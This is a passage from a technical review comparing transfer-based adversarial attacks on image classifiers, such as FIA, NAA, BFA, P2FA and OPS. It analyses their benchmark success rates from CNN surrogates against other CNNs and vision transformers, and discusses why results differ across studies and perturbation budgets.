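The attack on the loss suppresses the private feature, which lowers the surrogate's dog score by 4 points but makes the target more confident in the dog label. FIA uses the same budget on the shared feature and brings the target's dog score below 15, so the target gives the wrong label. FIA's change to these pixels raises the surrogate's dog score, but a real attack can change many other pixels, and in its original tests FIA still made its surrogates misclassify 89% to 99.8% of images.

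The example assumes that masking scrambles the private feature's gradient, but the evidence for this is indirect. Wang and colleagues compared three objectives at the same layer: unweighted feature distance, features weighted by the raw gradient, and features weighted by the averaged gradient. The averaged gradient worked best by a wide margin on every model they tried. The last two objectives differ only in the averaging, so the averaging helps. It may remove features private to the surrogate, as Wang and colleagues argue, or it may give a less noisy estimate of which features matter.

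Success against ordinary models peaked when the masks set 20% to 30% of the values to zero, and fell sharply at 50%, where the masks begin to destroy the object. Against adversarially trained models, 10% worked best. Using more copies improved success up to about 30 copies. As in the previous section, attacks on middle layers transferred better than attacks on early or late ones.

### FIA's original results

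The FIA paper uses a budget of 16/255, ten steps and 1,000 ImageNet-compatible images, conditions that the 2026 benchmark later adopted. The success rates below are for Inception-v4, a CNN that is not one of the three surrogates. NRDM maximises the plain feature distance at one layer. FDA, by Ganeshan and colleagues, sorts activations into those above and below average. PIDIM combines DIM's random resizing with a method that spreads the perturbation over small patches.

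| Attack | From Inception-v3 | From ResNet-152 | From VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 41.6% | 48.2% | 81.1% |
| NRDM | 60.3% | 59.1% | 72.8% |
| FDA | 42.4% | 52.3% | 76.7% |
| DIM | 64.6% | 72.2% | 87.0% |
| PIDIM | 70.5% | 76.6% | 89.5% |
| FIA | 83.5% | 81.1% | 95.6% |

With VGG-16 as the surrogate, NRDM and FDA do worse than MI-FGSM, so disrupting features without weighting them well can be worse than ignoring features altogether. FIA beats every other attack here, but its lead depends heavily on the surrogate. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, it beats PIDIM by 13 points on Inception-v4. With ResNet-152, it leads PIDIM by 4.5 points on Inception-v4 and by 0.1 to 3.1 points on the other five unseen CNNs.

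### Attribution along a path

FIA's gradients can understate the importance of a feature whose effect has saturated. Suppose the dog score rises by one point for each unit of a feature up to 5, then stays flat. If the feature is at 10, its gradient is zero, although removing the feature would lower the score by five points. Masking some of the image may not bring the feature below 5, in which case the gradient stays zero.

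Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Neuron Attribution-Based Attacks*, dealt with saturation by following the score along a path from a black image to the original. Their attack, NAA, is based on integrated gradients, which credit each pixel $i$ with

$$(x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial z_y}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\, d\alpha$$

where $x'$ is the black image. These credits add up to the difference between the scores of the two images. The chain rule then divides the total among the activations of the chosen layer. In the example, if the feature grows steadily from 0 to 10 along the path, its gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second. The average is 0.5, and multiplying by the feature's total change of 10 gives 5, its true contribution.

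Computing this exactly would take nearly a million gradient calculations at each point of the path. Zhang and colleagues therefore split the calculation into two sequences of gradients, one for the layers before the chosen layer and one for those after it, and assumed that the two are uncorrelated along the path. The credit for activation $j$ then simplifies to

$$A_j \approx \left([F_l(x)]_j - [F_l(x')]_j\right) \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{m=1}^{n} \frac{\partial z_y(x_m)}{\partial [F_l(x_m)]_j}$$

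where $x_1, \dots, x_n$ are images spaced evenly along the path. Each point now needs only one gradient calculation. The assumption is doubtful, because both sequences come from the same images. Zhang and colleagues suggest that it even helps transfer by loosening the link to the surrogate, but they did not run the exact version for comparison.

The NAA experiments also varied the influence of negative credits relative to positive ones, and of large credits relative to small ones. Equal treatment worked best in both cases. With those settings, NAA minimises the plain sum of the $A_j$. The black image's activations are constant, so they do not affect the search, and the sum reduces to FIA's objective with the weights averaged over darkened copies of the image instead of masked ones.

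In tests, this change raised the attack success rate on ordinary CNNs by 0.8 to 5.5 percentage points over FIA, averaging 2.9. The gains were often larger on adversarially trained models. When examples made on Inception-v3 were tested on an Inception-v3 trained on adversarial examples from three models, the success rate rose from 36.1% to 50.5%. The surrogates classified nearly all the original images correctly.

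### Other ways to average

Several later attacks also keep FIA's weighted sum and mainly change the images that supply the weights. *DANAA* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) replaces NAA's straight path with a curved one generated by an adversarial process. RPA, described in Wang and colleagues' 2026 benchmark, masks patches of various sizes instead of single values, which removes pieces of texture. FMAA uses FIA's masks but recalculates the weights at every attack step and adds them to a running total, much as MI-FGSM does with gradients. MFAA uses several layers, passing gradients from deeper to shallower ones to map where the important features are.

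SAFER alters the copies in two ways. Luo, Ge and Wang (2025), in *Disrupting Semantic and Abstract Features for Better Adversarial Transferability*, noted that masking mainly disturbs what they call semantic features, the broad content of the picture, whereas CNNs also rely heavily on abstract features such as fine texture and edges. Their method first divides the image into a grid and replaces some blocks with blocks from a picture of another category. It then expresses the result as a sum of wave patterns, from coarse to fine, using the discrete cosine transform $\mathcal{D}$, and mixes this spectrum with a rotated copy of itself:

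$$\mathcal{D}^{-1}\left[\mathcal{D}(x) + \mu \cdot \mathcal{R}(\mathcal{D}(x), \beta)\right]$$

Here $\mathcal{R}$ rotates the spectrum by a random angle $\beta$, and $\mu$ sets the mixing strength. Coarse patterns occupy only a small corner of the spectrum, so this second step disturbs mostly fine detail, an imbalance that the block replacement corrects.

To test the idea, Luo and colleagues added noise to the fine-detail corner of the spectrum before computing FIA's weights on Inception-v3. The attack's success on seven unseen models rose as the noisy square grew from 40 to 240 units a side, in a spectrum 299 units wide. But the largest square covers about 64% of the spectrum, so enlarging the square increased the total noise as well as the range of detail it reached. Adding equally strong noise to different parts of the spectrum would better test whether fine detail is what matters. The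 2026 benchmark does not include SAFER among its feature-level attacks.

### BFA and P2FA

The weights in FIA and NAA come from images that are not yet adversarial. *Improving the transferability of adversarial examples through black-box feature attacks* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced BFA, which takes its weights from the intermediate images of an I-FGSM attack on the surrogate. This is meant to give less weight to features specific to the surrogate and more to those that transfer. It makes sense if I-FGSM's early steps mainly disrupt features specific to the surrogate, because features that still support the class after those steps are then more likely to matter to other models. BFA also changes FIA's objective to treat supporting and opposing features separately.

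Li and colleagues also used the intermediate images of an I-FGSM run, but to find one direction along which the loss rises, whereas BFA uses them to decide which features to suppress. The 2026 benchmark attributes BFA's success to treating positive and negative features separately, but reports no ablation separating the effect of this change from that of the new source of weights.

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) showed in *Pixel2Feature Attack (P2FA)* that earlier feature-level attacks have essentially the effect of a single step in feature space, however many steps they take in pixel space. FIA's objective, for example, is the weighted sum $\sum_j w_j [F_l(x^{adv})]_j$, which is linear in the features, so its gradient with respect to them is always $w$. All ten pixel steps therefore pull the features in the same direction, even if the first few have already removed the most important feature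 and another now matters more. The argument fits FMAA less well, since FMAA recalculates its weights as it goes.

P2FA alters the features directly several times, using feature importance to guide each change. It then searches for pixel changes that produce the altered features. This inversion can only be approximate in general, because the altered features may not correspond to any image within the budget.

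### A generator trained to separate features

*Learning Transferable Adversarial Perturbations* (LTP) trains a generator $G$, a neural network that takes an image $x$ and outputs a perturbation $G(x)$. Training maximises the distance between the classifier's feature maps for the original image, $F_l(x)$, and for the altered image, $F_l(x + G(x))$, over a collection of images. LTP does not weight the features. A clipping step keeps the perturbation within the budget.

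Once trained, LTP's generator needs only one pass per image and no gradients. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, LTP fools VGG-16 on 99.8% of images, MobileNet-v2 on 98.4% and Inception-v3 on 98.8%. These rates are high for an objective that treats all features equally, possibly because a single generator has to work on thousands of images and can't rely on details that matter for only one. The weighted attacks get a little of this variety by averaging over altered copies of one image.

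The benchmark does not state which classifier was used to train each generator, so the comparison needs some caution. ResNet-50 is the benchmark's default surrogate, but three of the other generators score about 90% on VGG-16 and only about 70% on ResNet-50. Some of them may therefore have been trained with VGG-16, in which case their VGG-16 scores would not measure transfer.

### Transfer to other CNNs in the 2026 benchmark

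The table below gives the benchmark's results for the attacks that optimise each image separately, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. It also includes MI-FGSM and DIM, which attack the classification loss, for comparison.

| Attack | Source of the feature weights | VGG-16 | MobileNet-v2 | Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | None | 57.9% | 53.4% | 37.4% |
| DIM | None | 71.0% | 66.2% | 57.1% |
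| NAA | Path from a black image | 61.6% | 58.6% | 38.2% |
| FIA | Randomly masked values | 71.2% | 65.8% | 40.2% |
| FMAA | FIA's masks, updated at each step | 80.1% | 77.3% | 55.8% |
| RPA | Masked patches | 85.8% | 86.0% | 76.3% |
| DANAA | Curved adversarial path | 86.3% | 82.5% | 69.9% |
| BFA | Intermediate attack images | 94.1% | 92.3% | 84.8% |
| P2FA | Repeated changes to the features | 97.9% | 97.6% | 84.0% |

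BFA and P2FA clearly score highest. P2FA beats BFA on VGG-16 and MobileNet-v2, is about level with it on Inception-v3, and falls behind it on ViT. Attacks with almost the same objective get very different results. RPA and FIA differ mainly in the shape of their masks, yet RPA scores 36 points higher on Inception-v3.

In *Latent Transfer Attack*, Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues (2026) reran BFA, P2FA, MFAA and ILPD, but not FIA or NAA, as baselines for their own attack. For BFA, P2FA and ILPD, their results from ResNet-50 on these three CNNs are within about one point of the benchmark's. MFAA reached 86.4% on VGG-16, 84.7% on MobileNet-v2 and 70.8% on Inception-v3, close to DANAA. They used public implementations, perhaps the same ones as the benchmark, so the agreement shows that the scores are repeatable but not that the settings are the best possible.

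Their tests with other surrogates also show how unstable the ranking is. The figures below are success rates on Inception-v3:

| Attack | From ResNet-50 | From ResNet-152 | From VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P2FA | 83.1% | 95.3% | 69.8% |
| BFA | 85.7% | 89.8% | 88.6% |
| MFAA | 70.8% | 71.0% | 78.1% |
| ILPD | 71.1% | 76.2% | 86.2% |

P2FA is the best of the four attacks when the surrogate is ResNet-152 and the worst when it is VGG-16. BFA varies much less between surrogates, which makes it a safer choice for an attacker who can't test against the target. ILPD doesn't weight features, but it comes within 2.4 points of BFA when both use VGG-16. The FIA paper concluded that smaller, simpler surrogates such as VGG-16 produce more transferable images. This holds for MFAA and ILPD against Inception-v3, but P2FA does far better with the much deeper ResNet-152.

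### Why FIA scores so much lower in the benchmark

FIA's original results look very different from its 40.2% on Inception-v3 in the benchmark. The closest comparison is with the original tests of transfer from ResNet-152, a deeper network in the same family as the benchmark's ResNet-50. Those tests and the benchmark used the same budget, number of steps and kind of images.

| Target and attack | FIA paper, from ResNet-152 | 2026 benchmark, from ResNet-50 | Drop in points |
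|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, MI-FGSM | 72.8% | 57.9% | 14.9 |
| VGG-16, DIM | 88.4% | 71.0% | 17.4 |
| VGG-16, FIA | 91.5% | 71.2% | 20.3 |
| Inception-v3, MI-FGSM | 57.2% | 37.4% | 19.8 |
| Inception-v3, DIM | 80.3% | 57.1% | 23.2 |
| Inception-v3, FIA | 85.3% | 40.2% | 45.1 |

All three attacks transfer less well in the benchmark. On VGG-16, FIA loses only about three points more than DIM, so feature weighting doesn't explain most of its drop there. The benchmark uses a different surrogate and its own trained versions of the models, and it shrinks the images from 299 to 224 pixels. Any of these changes could make transfer harder for every attack. On Inception-v3, though, FIA loses about 22 points more than DIM, and that extra loss needs another explanation.

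Unreliable figures in the original FIA paper are unlikely to be the cause. Zhang and colleagues reran FIA for their NAA paper, using the same layers. For attacks crafted on Inception-v3 and Inception-ResNet-v2 and tested on ordinary CNNs, their results are within 1.5 points of the original ones in every case both papers report. On adversarially trained models, the two sets of results differ by up to nine points, in both directions.

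The choice of layer is a more plausible explanation. For each surrogate, the FIA paper tested a few middle layers and kept the one that worked best. For ResNet-152, this was the end of the second of four stages. ILA's success rate could change by more than 20 points between neighbouring layers, so a slightly wrong layer in ResNet-50 could account for the whole unexplained drop. RPA's 76.3% on Inception-v3 shows that attacks using a weighted sum of features can transfer well from this ResNet-50, at least with different masks or settings.

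NAA's results also suggest a problem with the settings. In the benchmark, it fools its own surrogate, ResNet-50, on only 84.7% of images, compared with 93% to 98% in the original paper. If NAA were just overfitting to ResNet-50, it should do well on that model. The low score suggests that the attack isn't moving the features effectively. Running FIA and NAA at each stage of the benchmark's ResNet-50 would largely settle whether the settings explain their low scores. Until someone does so, those scores are weak evidence against weighting features by importance.

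### Weak baselines

Wang and colleagues warn in the benchmark that unfair comparisons are common in research on transfer attacks, and several involve feature-level attacks. The FIA and NAA papers compare their attacks with NRDM and FDA but not with the earlier TAP and ILA, which both papers cite. In the benchmark, TAP beats FIA by more than 20 points on VGG-16. FIA's advance might have looked much smaller if the original tables had included TAP.

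Some baselines also seem to have used poor settings. In the NAA paper, adding two input transformations raises MI-FGSM's success from ResNet-152 to Inception-v3 from 54.1% to 81.8%, but lowers FDA's from 83.9% to 64.7%. Without them, FDA slightly beats FIA, which reaches 83.0%. The paper does not explain why FDA's success falls, and a 25-point margin over the weakened FDA is weak evidence for the value of better feature weights.

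There is a difference in computation too. FIA and NAA each use 30 additional gradient calculations per image, while MI-FGSM and DIM make do with ten in total. A baseline with the same number of calculations could average the loss gradient over several altered copies of the image at every step. Many recent attacks on the classification loss do this, and they are the strongest competition for feature-level attacks:

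| Attack | Method | VGG-16 | MobileNet-v2 | Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFA | Weighted features | 94.1% | 92.3% | 84.8% |
| P2FA | Repeated changes to features | 97.9% | 97.6% | 84.0% |
| MEF | Seeks images whose close neighbours also have a high loss | 95.3% | 94.1% | 91.4% |
| DeCoWA | Warps the image before computing gradients | 98.7% | 97.7% | 94.2% |
| OPS | Combines many transformations with random perturbations | 98.8% | 98.6% | 98.7% |

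None of the last three assigns weights to intermediate features, so an attack does not need feature weights to transfer well between CNNs. Weights may still help when combined with these methods. In the original tests of transfer from Inception-v3 to VGG-16, FIA succeeded 71.4% of the time, PIDIM 57.7%, and FIA with PIDIM's transformations 82.4%. The benchmark does not test such combinations, so it does not show whether feature weights would improve an attack as strong as OPS.

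## How often attacks made on convolutional networks fool vision transformers

The best feature-level attacks made on a ResNet-50 surrogate fool other undefended CNNs on 84% to 98% of images, but their success on transformers varies far more. In the benchmark of Wang, Ge and colleagues, P2FA fools Swin 83.2% of the time and ViT only 43.7%. The target model's design, size and training each account for some of this spread.

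### What could block the transfer

CNNs are designed to assume that neighbouring pixels are related and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it occurs. ViTs have to learn both from their training data. In *On Improving Adversarial Transferability of Vision Transformers*, Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021) attribute the basic difference between the two designs to this.

The difference starts in the first layer, where a ViT uses one learned matrix to turn the 768 numbers in each 16-by-16 patch into a vector. Suppose a perturbation contains a thin stripe that strongly activates one of ResNet-50's filters. If the stripe moves five pixels to the right, the filter responds about as strongly, but in a different place. In a ViT, the same move may split the stripe between two patches and change both vectors in unrelated ways. A perturbation tuned to small sliding filters may therefore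 have no consistent effect on a ViT's patches.

Fine detail may be a second obstacle to transfer. CNNs rely heavily on it, as Luo and colleagues noted when they designed SAFER. Shaar and colleagues argue that attacks on pixel values exploit this detail, which other architectures may ignore. They also measured the perturbations on 100 images and found that P2FA's had a larger share of their energy in fine patterns than those from their own attack. This result fits the explanation but doesn't test it. The same P2FA images fool Swin almost twice as often as ViT, so if fine detail is the obstacle, Swin must be much more sensitive to it than ViT is.

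CNNs and ViTs can also respond to the same parts of an image. In *Frontend Response-Oriented Input Transformation for Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) fed the same photographs to a CNN and a ViT and mapped where the early layers of each responded most strongly. The maps partly overlapped, mainly on object parts, boundaries and high-contrast textures. When the researchers stretched or distorted the photographs, some of the changes in the CNN's map also appeared in the ViT's. The maps show only where each model responds, and two models can compute quite different things from the same region. Still, an attack that disrupts the CNN's response to a shared region has some chance of affecting the ViT.

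Swin, PiT and Visformer are transformers with design features taken from CNNs. Swin computes attention within local windows, and PiT shrinks its grid of patches from stage to stage, as a CNN shrinks its feature maps. Visformer is closer still to a CNN, with convolutions in its early layers and attention only in the later ones. If the obstacles to transfer lie in the architecture, attacks made on CNNs should fool these models more often than they fool a plain ViT.

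### The first measurements

Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk (2021), in *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples*, ran one of the first large comparisons. For each pair of ImageNet models, they took 1,000 images that both models labelled correctly, attacked one model with FGSM, PGD and MI-FGSM at a perturbation budget of about 16/255, and recorded the highest of the three success rates on the other. Besides ResNets and ViTs, they tested two Big Transfer (BiT) models, which are CNNs pretrained on a much larger image collection.

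| Target model | From ResNet-50 | From ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|
| The other ResNet | 86.7% | 89.4% |
| BiT-50x1 (CNN) | 55.3% | 54.1% |
| BiT-152x4 (very large CNN) | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| ViT-B/16 | 23.8% | 25.9% |
| ViT-L/16 (larger ViT) | 18.8% | 22.1% |

Mahmood and colleagues concluded that adversarial examples made to fool one family of models rarely fool another. They therefore proposed a defence that picks either a ViT or a BiT at random to label each image. It worked well against attackers without access to the models, but they defeated it with an attack that used the gradients of both.

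BiT-152x4 is a CNN, yet ResNet-50's adversarial examples fool it about as rarely as they fool ViT-B/16. The ViTs in this test were also pretrained on a larger dataset, so some of their resistance may come from training and model size instead of attention. Extra training data can't be the whole explanation, because BiT-50x1 had it too and was fooled more than twice as often as BiT-152x4.

Attacks made on convolutional networks can also transfer poorly to models that contain convolutional layers. On CIFAR-10, at half the budget, examples made on a ResNet-164 fooled a model combining a ResNet with transformer layers 9.7% of the time and a plain ViT-B/16 8.1% of the time.

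Naseer and colleagues were mainly interested in attacks computed on ViTs, but they included two CNN surrogates for comparison, VGG-19 and the small network MNAS. They used 5,000 images that a ResNet-50 and a small ViT both labelled correctly. With MI-FGSM at 16/255, the success rates were:

| Target model | From VGG-19 | From MNAS |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-L (large transformer) | 12.8% | 18.9% |
| ViT-S (small transformer) | 28.4% | 40.6% |
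| T2T-7 (small transformer) | 47.7% | 60.0% |
| BiT-50 (CNN) | 36.2% | 34.8% |

The small transformer T2T-7 is easier to fool than the CNN BiT-50, and the three transformers differ more from one another in how easily they are fooled than many CNNs differ from transformers. Naseer and colleagues observed that smaller models were generally easier to fool than larger ones trained in the same way, and that better-trained models were harder to fool. A success rate "on vision transformers" is therefore hard to interpret without the model's name, size and training.

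### Rates from ResNet-50 at 16/255

The 2026 benchmark is the broadest current comparison. The table below lists the attack success rates it reports on four transformers and, for reference, on the CNN Inception-v3. All the attacks use a single ResNet-50 as the surrogate.

| Attack | Inception-v3 | Visformer | Swin | PiT | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 17.7% | 14.4% | 15.7% | 11.7% | 7.5% |
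| MI-FGSM | 37.4% | 26.2% | 28.1% | 22.5% | 14.5% |
| FIA | 40.2% | 33.2% | 33.1% | 19.9% | 12.6% |
| DANAA | 69.9% | 54.3% | 51.6% | 36.0% | 23.4% |
| RPA | 76.3% | 63.4% | 62.1% | 47.5% | 35.9% |
| P2FA | 84.0% | 86.0% | 83.2% | 64.9% | 43.7% |
| BFA | 84.8% | 85.8% | 82.3% | 73.2% | 52.7% |
| MEF | 91.4% | 88.7% | 88.3% | 80.8% | 68.4% |
| DRA | 95.0% | 88.7% | 86.4% | 77.7% | 75.3% |
| OPS | 98.7% | 97.1% | 96.3% | 95.3% | 90.6% |

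ViT is the hardest model to fool in every row, and PiT is the next hardest. BFA and P2FA fool Visformer and Swin, which keep the most CNN-like structure, about as often as they fool Inception-v3. This ordering is consistent with architecture being the obstacle to transfer, but the four transformers also differ in size and training.

On ViT, BFA beats P2FA by nine points, although P2FA does better on VGG-16. FIA does slightly worse than MI-FGSM, the basic attack it builds on, but its scores on CNNs suggest that the benchmark used a poorly chosen layer for it.

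The last three attacks in the table, MEF, OPS and DRA, do not define their objective on intermediate features. MEF and OPS already beat BFA on the CNNs, and DRA fine-tunes the surrogate before attacking it. All three beat BFA on ViT, as do five other attacks in the benchmark that use a single ResNet-50 and no feature-level objective. OPS drops only eight points from Inception-v3 to ViT, compared with 32 for BFA and 40 for P2FA. The weak transfer of feature-level attacks to ViT therefore does not reflect a fixed limit on transfer between the two architectures.

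OPS may lead partly because it uses more computation. Attacks of its type average the gradient over many altered copies of the image, and more copies generally give better transfer. When Liu, Ye and colleagues gave OPS and five similar attacks 21 copies per step each, their own method ranked first most often and OPS no longer stood out. Comparing BFA and OPS with equal computation would be fairer than the comparison in the table.

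Adding more CNN surrogates helps less than improving the attack. In the benchmark, a basic attack on four CNNs at once, including ResNet-50, fools ViT 32.2% of the time. That is more than twice MI-FGSM's rate but well below BFA's rate from ResNet-50 alone.

These figures include images that the target would have mislabelled without an attack, though for ViT the correction is small. ViT's ordinary error rate can hardly exceed 7.5%, because that is the lowest rate for any untargeted attack on it (I-FGSM). Even with an ordinary error rate of 7.5%, BFA would still fool ViT on 48.9% of the images that it would otherwise label correctly, and P2FA on 39.1%.

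### Changing the surrogate

Shaar and colleagues repeated the test with two other CNNs as surrogates. Their ResNet-50 results are close to the benchmark's. The largest difference is on ViT, where P2FA scores about four points lower.

| Attack and target | From VGG-16 | From ResNet-50 | From ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFA on ViT-B/16 | 30.4% | 49.5% | 66.6% |
| P2FA on ViT-B/16 | 15.2% | 39.4% | 57.7% |
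| ILPD on ViT-B/16 | 32.9% | 46.1% | 55.0% |
| BFA on Swin-T | 74.8% | 83.4% | 88.1% |
| P2FA on Swin-T | 63.4% | 82.5% | 90.0% |
| ILPD on Swin-T | 79.0% | 66.5% | 71.5% |

Replacing ResNet-50 with ResNet-152 as the surrogate raises BFA's success on ViT by 17 points and P2FA's by 18. This is a large gain for an attacker, who only has to download a different model. BFA trails MEF by about the same amount in the benchmark, although MEF would probably gain from the deeper surrogate too.

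Adversarial images made on VGG-16 transfer well to other CNNs but poorly to ViT. BFA images made on VGG-16 fool Inception-v3 slightly more often than those made on ResNet-50, but they fool ViT only 30.4% of the time. With ILPD, switching the surrogate from ResNet-50 to VGG-16 raises the success rate on Inception-v3, Visformer and Swin by 13 to 15 points each and lowers it on ViT by 13. So Visformer and Swin behave like CNNs here. This comparison is better evidence for the role of architecture than the ordering in a single table, because each target model stays the same while the surrogate changes.

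Attacks made on deeper CNNs do not always transfer better. Liu, Ye and colleagues found that their attack, which distorts the image before computing gradients, often worked better when made on ResNet-18 than on ResNet-101. They list five CNNs, Visformer and Swin as the targets for this result. In 2021, Mahmood and colleagues found that basic attacks made on ResNet-152 did only two or three points better against ViTs than those made on ResNet-50, so large gains from depth may depend on the attack.

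A more recent CNN can make a larger difference. In *Shared Vulnerabilities*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues used OPS to make attacks on ConvNeXt-B, a CNN whose design borrows from transformers, and these fooled a ViT-B on 92.8% of images. OPS attacks made on ResNet-50 fooled it on 65.0%. Much of the apparent gap between CNNs and transformers may therefore be a gap between ResNet-50 and newer models. If so, by using ResNet-50 as the default surrogate, the field understates what an attacker with a CNN can do.

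### Why a second study finds much lower rates

That 65.0% is itself far below the 90.6% that OPS scores on ViT in the benchmark. Both studies use ResNet-50 as the surrogate, a budget of 16/255 and images from the same ImageNet-compatible collection, yet every attack they share does worse in the July 2026 study of Wang, Zheng and colleagues:

| Attack | ViT, benchmark | ViT-B, July study | Swin, benchmark | Swin-B, July study |
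|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFA | 52.7% | 30.6% | 82.3% | 52.2% |
| P2FA | 43.7% | 16.2% | 83.2% | 33.4% |
| MEF | 68.4% | 33.8% | 88.3% | 43.8% |
| AWT | 60.0% | 39.2% | 81.3% | 46.4% |
| OPS | 90.6% | 65.0% | 96.3% | 67.2% |

AWT, which has not come up before, adjusts the surrogate's weights during the attack to make its loss smoother.

One cause is that the July study uses only images that were classified correctly before the attack, which removes ordinary errors. For ViT, this can account for only about four points of BFA's 22-point drop. Leaving out the more difficult images could lower the rate further.

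The filter alone could explain the drop for ViT, but not the drop for Swin. BFA makes the benchmark's ViT mislabel 527 of 1,000 images. If the July study had used the same ViT and half of the same images, the ViT would have mislabelled 153 of the 500 images that passed the filter and 374 of the 500 that did not, a rate of 75% on the excluded images, which is high but possible. For Swin, the same calculation requires 562 mislabelled images out of 500, which is impossible.

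The remainder must come from the models or the attack settings. The July study uses Swin-B, while the benchmark's Swin scores closely match those Shaar and colleagues obtained on the smaller Swin-T. Wang, Zheng and colleagues call their other transformer ViT-B but don't name the checkpoint (the set of trained weights), and two checkpoints of one architecture can differ greatly in how easily they are fooled.

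*Vision Transformers* (2025) reports on an attack that places a visible patch designed to fool CNNs in the image, instead of changing every pixel slightly. The attack fooled one ViT-Base model 66.4% of the time and another with the same architecture but different training 40.0% of the time. Across four ViT variants, the rates ranged from 40% to over 99%.

The attack settings also differ. The July study lists a step size of 4/255 (a quarter of the budget), while the benchmark uses 1.6/255. P2FA's success rate falls by a larger proportion than those of the other attacks on both transformers, so it may be more sensitive to such changes. Running both sets of images through both sets of models would separate these causes. Until then, the safest reading is that BFA from a ResNet-50 fools a base-sized ViT on about a third to a half of images at this budget, depending on the weights and images.

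### Smaller budgets and chosen labels

Wang, Zheng and colleagues consider a perturbation limit of 16/255 too permissive, and their main test uses 4/255. Each cell below gives the untargeted success rate on the same 500 images, first at 16/255 and then at 4/255. FAP trains a generator that perturbs selected image frequencies.

| Attack | ResNet-50 (surrogate) | ConvNeXt-B (CNN) | ViT-B | Swin-B | Average, unseen models |
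|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 100.0 → 100.0 | 8.8 → 3.4 | 3.0 → 1.4 | 6.8 → 3.6 | 6.2 → 2.8 |
| FAP | 99.8 → 99.6 | 24.6 → 9.2 | 11.2 → 2.6 | 15.4 → 5.2 | 17.1 → 5.7 |
| BFA | 100.0 → 99.8 | 71.4 → 13.2 | 30.6 → 2.0 | 52.2 → 5.6 | 51.4 → 6.9 |
| P2FA | 100.0 → 94.2 | 41.0 → 10.8 | 16.2 → 1.2 | 33.4 → 4.4 | 30.2 → 5.5 |
| AWT | 100.0 → 99.4 | 65.0 → 14.4 | 39.2 → 3.0 | 46.4 → 7.0 | 50.2 → 8.1 |
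| MEF | 100.0 → 100.0 | 70.6 → 15.6 | 33.8 → 2.8 | 43.8 → 7.4 | 49.4 → 8.6 |
| OPS | 99.8 → 96.4 | 83.4 → 21.8 | 65.0 → 8.2 | 67.2 → 13.0 | 71.9 → 14.3 |

At the small budget of 4/255, every attack still fools the surrogate almost every time but rarely fools ViT-B. BFA fools ViT-B on ten images, plain PGD on seven and P2FA on six. These counts are too small to rank the three attacks, so the feature-level objectives have no visible benefit on this model. Only OPS does much better than PGD on ViT-B, and it still fails on more than nine images in ten. On ConvNeXt-B, BFA keeps a clear advantage, fooling it on 13.2% of images, compared with 3.4% for PGD.

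The study's other tests require the target model to give one particular wrong label. At 16/255, the targeted success rates were:

| Attack | ResNet-50 (surrogate) | ConvNeXt-B | ViT-B | Swin-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 99.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| FAP | 73.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| BFA | 27.0% | 0.8% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| P2FA | 64.4% | 1.4% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| AWT | 13.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
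| MEF | 61.8% | 3.2% | 0.4% | 1.2% |
| OPS | 100.0% | 20.2% | 10.6% | 4.4% |

At 4/255, no targeted attack transferred to any unseen model, except that OPS made ConvNeXt-B predict the chosen label on 0.8% of images. On the surrogate, the targeted success rates were 99.4% for PGD, 95.0% for OPS, 94.0% for FAP, 37.8% for P2FA, 27.2% for MEF, 23.4% for BFA and 0% for AWT. Wang, Zheng and colleagues consider this test too strict to be a main measure.

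The low targeted scores of BFA and AWT are weak evidence about transfer, because these attacks seldom produce the chosen label even on the surrogate. BFA suppresses features that support the correct class, which does not push the image towards any other particular class. More steps don't seem to help, since BFA takes 300 steps towards a chosen label in the benchmark and succeeds on only 24.8% of images on ResNet-50 and 1.0% on ViT.

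Other attacks do much better on the same task. L2T, which learns which image transformations to combine at each step, makes the benchmark's ViT give the chosen label on 41.5% of images and Swin on 84.3%. CFM, which was designed for targeted attacks and mixes features from unaltered images into the surrogate's layers while computing the loss, reaches 21.6% on ViT. Targeted attacks can therefore transfer from a CNN to a ViT at 16/255, and the near-zero rates in the July study are partly due to which attacks it included.

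### The dispute over 16/255

Wang, Zheng and colleagues argue that a large perturbation budget can obscure why an adversarial example transfers. Two models may share a weakness, so that the same small perturbation changes the label in both. Or the perturbation may damage the image, blurring or covering details that any model needs, in which case many models would make mistakes without sharing a weakness. An untargeted test counts both as successes. A smaller budget leaves less room for damage, and a targeted test largely excludes it, since damage alone would rarely lead a model to one chosen label out of 1,000.

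They support this with an experiment that changed only the surrogate. PGD images from an adversarially trained Swin-B fooled the undefended models on an average of 78.5% of images, compared with 6.2% for those from an ordinary ResNet-50. They argue that a result that depends so heavily on the surrogate can overstate how well attacks transfer. But the experiment does not show that the successful images were more damaged, since the same result would appear if the adversarially trained model shared more weaknesses with the undefended models.

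The 6.2% is also the best evidence against the argument that changing pixel values by up to 16/255 is enough by itself to break these models. PGD has the same limit as BFA, but on the same images it fools ViT-B only 3.0% of the time, against BFA's 30.6%, so the pattern of the change must matter. BFA's perturbations could still be covering up useful detail better than PGD's do, without exploiting any weakness that ResNet-50 and ViT-B share.

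The collapse at 4/255 doesn't settle whether the ViT shares the surrogate's weakness either, because an attack can fail at a small budget even if it does. Suppose a ViT and the surrogate both score "dog" 10 points above the next class, and each 1/255 of budget lowers the surrogate's lead by 5 points and the ViT's by 0.8. At 4/255, the surrogate's lead falls by 20 points and the ViT's by 3.2, so the attack fools only the surrogate. At 16/255, the ViT's lead falls by 12.8 points and its label changes too. The perturbation points in the same direction in both tests, but the smaller one fails because the ViT responds less strongly. Success rates at several budgets between 4/255 and 16/255 would show how strongly each target responds, which neither end of the range can show alone.

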